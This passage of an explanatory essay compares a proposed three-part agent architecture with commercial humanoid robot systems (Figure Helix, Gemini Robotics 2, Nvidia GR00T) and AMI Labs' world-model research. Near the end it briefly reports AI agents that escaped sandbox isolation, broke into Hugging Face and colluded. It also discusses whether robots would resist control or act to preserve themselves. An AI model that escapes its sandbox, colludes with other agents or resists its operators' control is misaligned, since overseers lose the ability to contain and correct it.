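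Guidi, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents*, propose an agent with three kinds of control. A Pavlovian part, named after Ivan Pavlov's experiments with dogs, makes the agent approach or avoid places that it associates with good or bad outcomes. A habitual part learns the value of each action from experience, and a planning part uses a learned world model. An arbiter combines the estimates of the last two, giving more weight to planning when the model has been predicting well. With an arbitration probability p, the combined value could be

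Q(a) = p × Q_plan(a) + (1 − p) × Q_habit(a).

The Pavlovian part then adds a bias, which has to differ between actions to affect the agent's choice, because that choice depends only on the differences between the actions' values. If moving forward has a value of 2 and moving back has a value of 1, the agent moves forward 73 per cent of the time under a common rule for turning values into probabilities. Adding 5 to both values doesn't change this probability, but adding 1 to the value of moving back makes the two actions equally likely.

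Guidi and colleagues tested parts of this in a simulation where four drone-like agents had to locate a radio transmitter. The grid measured 24 by 36 metres and had obstacles, areas without GPS, and gates from which the agents had a clear line to the transmitter. Over 60 runs, the researchers compared habit learning alone, habits with Pavlovian cues, habits with planning, and all three together. Agents with Pavlovian cues learned much sooner than those with habits alone, and agents with all three learned fastest.

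However, the Pavlovian agents also had more information about where to go, because they gained 5 points for entering a gate and lost 5 for entering an area without GPS. A habit learner given the same points as part of its ordinary reward might have improved too.

The arbiter itself remains a proposal. None of the four conditions replaced it with fixed weights or removed it while keeping the controllers. The planning method tested was Dyna-Q, which practises on simulated experience between real moves. Standard Dyna-Q uses simulated and real experience to update the same action values, so it has no separate plan for an arbiter to weigh against a habit. Guidi and colleagues list better arbitration as future work, particularly for environments that change quickly.

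## Modular agents in use

The controllers in Guidi and colleagues' simulation had to share each decision, but several companies now control humanoid robots with a slow model that works out what to do and a fast model below it that moves the body. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that many humanoid robots have this "dual-system" design. The slow model is usually a vision-language model, a network that interprets images and text together. The fast one is often a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands.

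### From an instruction to a movement

The California company Figure makes humanoid robots and the Helix models that control them. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a version with three layers. If the robot is told to put away some clean bowls, System 2 interprets the instruction and the scene, then chooses a step such as carrying the bowls to the counter. It passes this step to System 1 as a latent goal, a set of numbers rather than a sentence. System 1 combines the goal with readings from the cameras, fingertips and joints, and sets a target for every joint 200 times a second. System 0 turns these targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced.

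System 2 runs much less often, about seven to nine times a second in the original Helix, according to Curiosity, an online guide to AI models. At eight times a second, each latent goal would cover 25 sets of joint targets and 125 sets of motor commands, so the robot could react to a slipping bowl before System 2 ran again. Figure's *Helix*, the announcement of the original model, describes two robots working together. Each robot's System 1 quickly adjusts to the other robot's movements while the goal from System 2 stays the same.

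Figure divided the work by speed rather than by body part. Many older robots switched between separate controllers for walking and handling objects, so they had to walk, stop, steady themselves, reach and then walk again. Helix 02 controls the arms and legs together because lifting a bowl shifts a robot's balance and taking a step changes what it can reach. System 0 learned to balance by imitating more than 1,000 hours of human movement in simulation, and it replaced 109,504 lines of handwritten code. Its training did not involve bowls, so the household goal affects it only through the joint targets from System 1.

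Google DeepMind released its latest system, Gemini Robotics 2, in July 2026. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) gives the example of telling a humanoid called Apollo 2 to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. A reasoning model called Gemini Robotics ER 2 interprets such instructions, works out the steps and directs a vision-language-action model to carry them out. The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and puts it in the bin. ER 2 tracks progress and can have the robot retry a failed step. Parada doesn't say how often either model runs, but says that tasks can last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

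The action model accepts language, so ER 2 can give it each step in words. Engineers could read these messages in a log, whereas they would first have to learn to interpret Helix's latent goals. Readable messages make it easier to check a plan before the robot acts, although the words may leave out details that affect how the robot moves.

Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes tests in which ER 2 stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. This simple guardrail depends on the same model that directs the task, so if ER 2 fails to detect someone, it won't stop the robot for them. Google DeepMind also uses conventional physical safety measures and has introduced a benchmark that tests whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe actions and asks a person for help when unsure.

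Nvidia offers its GR00T models to other robot makers. It describes the first version, GR00T N1, as a dual-system design inspired by human cognition, and shows it moving a dragon fruit from a cutting board to a plate. A vision-language model interprets the image and the instruction about 10 times a second and passes a latent representation of both to an action model, which produces movements at 120 steps a second. The paper *NVIDIA Isaac GR00T N1* reports tests in simulation and on two kinds of humanoid robot. Because Nvidia supplies the model rather than the finished robot, the robot's maker and operator have to provide a way to stop it.

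Nvidia has since released GR00T N1.7 in early access with a commercial licence and previewed a successor, N2, which it calls a world action model. Such a model predicts both how the scene will change and how the robot should move, so it combines a world model and an actor in one network, much as Dreamer 4 does.

Companies can also combine parts from different suppliers. NVIDIA (2026) announced a humanoid robot for university researchers. It has a body from Unitree, hands from Sharpa, and NVIDIA's own computer and models. The parts come from a market, as in Hanson's reading of Drexler, but once assembled they move a single body towards one goal.

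### Chores in 30 unfamiliar homes

Much of the public evidence about these robots comes from demonstrations. In the best-known demonstration of Helix 02, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes without human help. It performed 61 actions in the right order, closed a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot. This shows that the three layers can work together for several minutes, but Figure didn't report how many attempts the robot needed.

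Figure published measured results for the next version, Helix 2.5, in September 2026. The company rented 30 homes around San Francisco Bay, where its robots tidied toys, folded towels and made beds. It compared two versions of the model that differed only in pretraining. One started from random weights, and the other had first learned from Index, Figure's collection of recordings of people doing everyday activities. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박정환, 2026) gives the number of successful trials for each chore.

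| Task | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Fold four towels and put them in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Put 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Make a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

The rules were strict. A robot got no credit for an unfinished chore, had a minute for each toy and three minutes for each towel, and failed the trial if a person had to step in for safety. Small differences in reliability therefore had a large effect on the results. If there are 14 toys and the robot puts each one away with probability p, independently of the others, it finishes the job with probability

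p¹⁴.

A success rate of 40 per cent then corresponds to a p of about 0.94, and a rate of 5 per cent to a p of about 0.81. Pretraining may therefore have reduced the robot's misses from about one toy in five to about one in sixteen.

Figure trained a separate version of the model for each chore, using examples recorded elsewhere, and didn't adjust it for the test homes. The trials therefore measure how well a robot can repeat a familiar chore with unfamiliar furniture and objects, not whether one version can choose among chores or learn a new one from an instruction. According to Figure, the robot succeeded in more than half of its trials in homes it had never seen. If that is right, the industry critics cited in 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) go too far in saying that the model doesn't generalise at all.

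*Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, an article by the Chinese news outlet Tencent Tech, describes another of Figure's experiments. Figure trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, the largest amount being eight times the smallest, and found that each doubling of the data improved their predictions of the robot's next action. The improvement was regular enough for Figure to forecast the largest model's error before training it. But a smaller prediction error doesn't always help a robot finish chores, as Min and colleagues' experiments with world models showed.

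### Robots at work

Figure also has some of the best evidence of robots doing paid work. Fox (2026) reports in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* that the company's previous robot, Figure 02, handled more than 90,000 components at BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and contributed to more than 30,000 vehicles. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports in *figure ai* that 40 of the newer Figure 03 robots have since gone to the same factory. These numbers show that the robots did useful work over a long period, but we can't tell how much of it they did unaided without a record of errors and human interventions.

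There is less evidence for the other two systems. Nvidia says LG Electronics, AGIBOT and three other companies are adopting GR00T for industrial humanoids, but this doesn't show that the robots are at work. Google DeepMind has made its planner, ER 2, available to developers, but has given its action models only to early-access partners. Developers can therefore use ER 2 with a different action model. The company clearly deploys these modules separately, although a robot that uses both still has one task at a time.

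### AMI Labs

LeCun's design is much further from commercial use. He left Meta in late 2025, after roughly 12 years as its chief AI scientist, and founded AMI Labs to build world models. The company has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he explained the move at a conference in July 2026 by saying that large language models are a dead end. The commercial robots make this judgement look too sweeping, since Helix 02 started from a vision-language model and Gemini Robotics 2 still uses one to plan. Figure, however, pretrained Helix 2.5 only on recordings of human activity, without starting from a language model. This is closer to LeCun's view of how machines should learn about the physical world, although Figure then trained the model further on examples of each chore.

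Tech Times reports that preprints from researchers around LeCun in late May 2026 supported the JEPA's training target with a proof but also found that current models remain brittle. Pascale Fung, a researcher at AMI, presented the case for JEPA world models at a machine-learning conference in July. According to 雷峰网's account of her talk, *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*, these models have a structural advantage over models that generate images. JEPA planners can already move robot arms towards a goal picture, but these are research systems.

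AMI has explored uses in manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors through partnerships. But in September 2026, its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and declined to discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). AMI hasn't shown a product or a complete version of the 2022 design. Nor has it shown a machine whose configurator sets its own subgoals while a fixed intrinsic cost judges every plan, so LeCun's proposal to put guardrails in that cost hasn't been tested in the field.

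### Where the limits come from

The commercial robots each behave as a unit. When Helix 2.5 fumbles a duvet, it may step back, change its stance or walk round to the other side of the bed, using its arms, legs and cameras together for the same chore. But these robots are agents in a weaker sense than LeCun's machine. Helix 2.5 learned from examples to predict the next action, so it can pursue a chore without comparing the expected costs of several plans. ER 2 is closer to LeCun's machine because it works out steps towards a goal and checks whether they succeeded.

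Their tasks are mostly bounded because of the instructions, the hardware and the operator, not because the robots have modules. The instruction usually describes a result, such as a basket full of toys, and ER 2 can recognise when a task has ended. Figure 03 runs for five hours on a charge, carries up to 20 kilograms and walks at 1.2 metres per second. The operator can set a time limit, step in or switch the robot off. The same three layers would have a task with no end if the robot had a charger in the room and an instruction to keep the house tidy from now on.

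Separating the parts doesn't guarantee these limits either. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be isolated, but METR found that they had worked together. Separation failed to keep that system bounded, whether one blames the agents or, as LeCun does, the sandboxes. The agents were copies of language models rather than brain-like modules with different jobs, so the case is evidence only about whether separation keeps a system bounded.

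The robots in use have also had little chance to show whether they would resist control, because their makers haven't given them long-term drives like those in LeCun's intrinsic cost. Fox reports that Figure recently scrapped most of its Figure 02 robots by having them jump into a furnace of molten steel in Finland. The company trained a new model for the jump, using stunt performers' movements as a reference. The robots' obedience is weak evidence about agents in general, because nothing in that training gave them a reason to stay out of the furnace, whereas a machine that planned ahead to avoid damage to itself would have had one.
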